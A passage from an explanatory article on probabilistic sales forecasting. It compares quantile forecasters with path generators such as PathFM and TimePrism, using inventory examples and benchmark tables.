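However, when each period depends directly only on the one before it, the correlation fades quickly as periods get further apart. With ρ = 0.5, weeks four apart have a correlation of 0.06. If any two of the shop's weeks really have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of a four-week total is 95 units, but the completion gives 86. For twelve weeks the true figure is 265 and the completion gives 170, so an order meant to be enough 95% of the time would be enough only 85% of the time. This error would be large for products like Amazon's steady sellers, whose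 safety stock grew faster than the number of weeks.

### Generating the whole path at once

PathFM, the model that Yao and colleagues built, produces paths without a completion. It uses flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data. Each training step works like this:

1. Take an actual future from the training data and rescale it by the level and spread of its history.
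2. Draw one random noise value for each future period.
3. Choose a random t between 0 and 1, and mix the two: (1 − t) × noise + t × future.
4. Give the network this mixture, t and the history, and train it to predict future − noise, which is the direction from the noise to the future.

Suppose the rescaled future is (1.0, 0.6, 0.8), the noise is (−0.4, 0.9, 0.2) and t is 0.5. The network receives the mixture (0.3, 0.75, 0.5), and its target output is the future minus the noise, (1.4, −0.3, 0.6). Many different futures, combined with different noise, can produce the same mixture, so the network learns the average direction.

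PathFM generates a path by starting from random noise and repeatedly moving it a short way in the direction the network predicts, until t reaches 1. Each new draw of noise gives another path. The network works on all the periods together at every step, so it can link a busy first week to a busy second one without drawing the weeks in order. The original network needs about ten steps, but Yao and colleagues trained a copy to reach nearly the same end point in one or two.

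On long horizons, PathFM still continues each path from the part it has already generated, but it does this less often than DeepAR because it generates hundreds of periods at a time.

The table compares the larger version of PathFM with four other foundation models. It shows each quantile model with its best completion. Sundial, like PathFM, generates paths by flow matching. Toto-1.0 draws its paths one block of periods at a time and feeds each block back in to draw the next. The single-period column gives the fev-bench skill.

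| Model | Single periods | All six path scores | Total | Highest value | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM-300M | 47.4% | 54.6% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| TimesFM-3 | 49.0% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 48.6% | 61.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 52.7% | 53.8% | 47.2% | 58.6% |
| Sundial | 33.4% | 40.1% | 42.8% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 40.8% | 24.6% | 40.4% | −13.7% | 48.3% |

PathFM-300M scored 0.5458 on the combined path score and TimesFM-3 scored 0.5446. This difference could easily be noise, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to 0.013. PathFM did better on the highest value, which would set the shop's packing capacity, and TimesFM-3 did better on the total, which would set its stock. On this evidence, a good quantile model with a simple completion is about as useful as the best path generator.

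PathFM also matches Chronos-2 in single-period accuracy, so a model can output paths without losing accuracy there. Sundial, an earlier model of the same type, was much less accurate. Toto-1.0 has respectable skill in single periods, but its forecasts of the highest value are worse than naive forecasts. It predicts a separate distribution for each period within a block, so its paths are probably too jagged.

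Yao and colleagues measured what PathFM has learned about dependence by keeping all of its sampled values and changing only how they were joined into paths. With 128 paths per forecast, PathFM's own pairing scored 55.2%, pairing by the correlation with the previous period scored 53.2%, and random pairing scored 46.7%. PathFM's pairing therefore had an average loss 4% lower than correlation pairing and 16% lower than random pairing. It was better than correlation pairing on all six scores.

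PathFM's advantage over a completed quantile model is clearest when the history is short. With only 64 past observations, PathFM scored 43.4% and TimesFM-3 40.3%, a significant difference. With 8,192 observations, the gap shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer significant. A correlation estimated from 64 values is unreliable, and a retailer with weekly data often has no more than 64.

Training directly on path functionals didn't help. When Yao and colleagues added the CRPS of the path's average and maximum to the training objective, the combined score fell by 0.3 points. Adding the energy score made no difference.

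PathFM's forecasts are still somewhat overconfident. With 512 paths, its 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes. The main benchmark uses only 32 paths per forecast, so the 0.95 quantile of a total depends on the one or two highest paths. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about orders that aim for a high service level.

One result favours step-by-step sampling. Yao and colleagues also ran models for 4,096 steps on 135 simulated chaotic systems, which never settle down. The first version of Chronos, which samples one value at a time as DeepAR does, stayed much closer to the systems' true long-run distribution than Chronos-2 did, with a distance of 0.41 against 9.69. PathFM's distance was 0.25. The comparison between the two Chronos models is uneven, because the researchers fed back random samples for the first and point forecasts for Chronos-2. But it does show that a series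 can lose its variability when a planner extends a quantile model's forecast by feeding back its central values.

Yao and colleagues didn't test DeepAR or measure the cost of any decision. DeepAR's low skill in single periods on fev-bench makes it unlikely that its paths would match PathFM's across such a varied set of tasks. The outcome is much less certain for one retailer's thousands of products, because DeepAR would learn from that retailer's own sales, including those at Christmas and during promotions. A company could also combine the two kinds of model, though none of these studies tried it. It would take each week's values from a quantile forecaster and arrange them into paths using the rank order of DeepAR's samples, as ensemble copula coupling does for weather forecasts.

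### A list of futures with probabilities

Dai and colleagues propose to do without sampling altogether. Their model, TimePrism, outputs a fixed list of complete futures, called scenarios, and a probability for each:

1. Split the history into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder.
2. Use one linear layer to turn the trend into 25 possible future trends, and another to turn the remainder into 25 possible seasonal patterns.
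3. Add every trend to every pattern, which gives 625 scenarios.
4. Use a third linear layer to give each scenario a probability, so that all 625 add up to 1.

Training moves the scenario closest to the actual future even closer to it and raises its probability. The other scenarios change little, so they can specialise in different kinds of future.

An optimiser can use such a list almost as it uses sampled paths. It replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

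minimise over x: Σ over scenarios n, p(n) × F(x, scenario n)

Suppose the shop's four totals of 210, 270, 330 and 390 units have probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. If each missing unit costs 9 and each spare unit costs 1, ordering 330 has an expected cost of 87 and ordering 390 has an expected cost of 117. When the four totals were equally likely, 390 was the best order.

An optimiser can use sampled paths without a separate probability for each one. With 200 paths, each gets a weight of 1/200, and likely futures appear more often in the sample. Dai and colleagues criticise sampled paths for having no probabilities attached, but DeepAR can also calculate the probability density of any path. A weighted list would help in practice by covering the possible futures with fewer paths, which makes the optimiser's problem smaller.

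Shortening the list carries the same risk as scenario reduction. If the shop kept only the three most likely scenarios, it would still order 330 units, but the predicted cost would fall from 87 to 63.

The scenarios are also too smooth, because training pulls each one towards the average of the futures closest to it. If one scenario stands for two equally likely futures, with sales of 70 then 130 units and 130 then 70, it becomes 100 then 100. The total is right, but the peak is 100 instead of 130, so a shop that sized its packing room from this scenario would make it too small. A scenario's probability is the chance that the actual future is closer to it than to any other scenario, not the chance that the scenario itself comes true.

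The table gives the CRPS on three of the five datasets, where lower is better. TimeGrad and TACTiS-2 are neural networks that generate paths.

| Model | Electricity | Exchange rates | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.376 | 1.22 | 0.375 |
| DeepAR | 0.997 | 0.701 | 0.583 |
| TimeGrad | 0.232 | 0.845 | 0.241 |
| TACTiS-2 | 0.299 | 0.648 | 0.236 |
| TimePrism, 1 scenario | 0.409 | 0.596 | 0.199 |
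| TimePrism, 16 scenarios | 0.414 | 0.611 | 0.137 |
| TimePrism, 625 scenarios | 0.133 | 0.468 | 0.085 |

TimePrism with 625 scenarios scores much better than the other models, but its result with one scenario casts doubt on the comparison. A single scenario is a point forecast, and this one comes from a simple linear model. It still beat DeepAR on all three datasets and every path-sampling model on exchange rates and solar power. Poorly chosen settings for the other models would explain that better than any advantage of scenarios.

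The scores also don't measure dependence between periods, because this version of the CRPS adds up the errors of the separate periods. A second measure, the error of the closest path in the set, favours larger sets, and TimePrism had 625 scenarios while the sampling models had 100 paths.

Dai and colleagues leave tests on real decisions to future work. For a problem like Wang and colleagues' factory, which could handle only 9 to 15 paths, the results with few paths are the ones that matter. On electricity and exchange rates, TimePrism did no better with 16 scenarios than with one.
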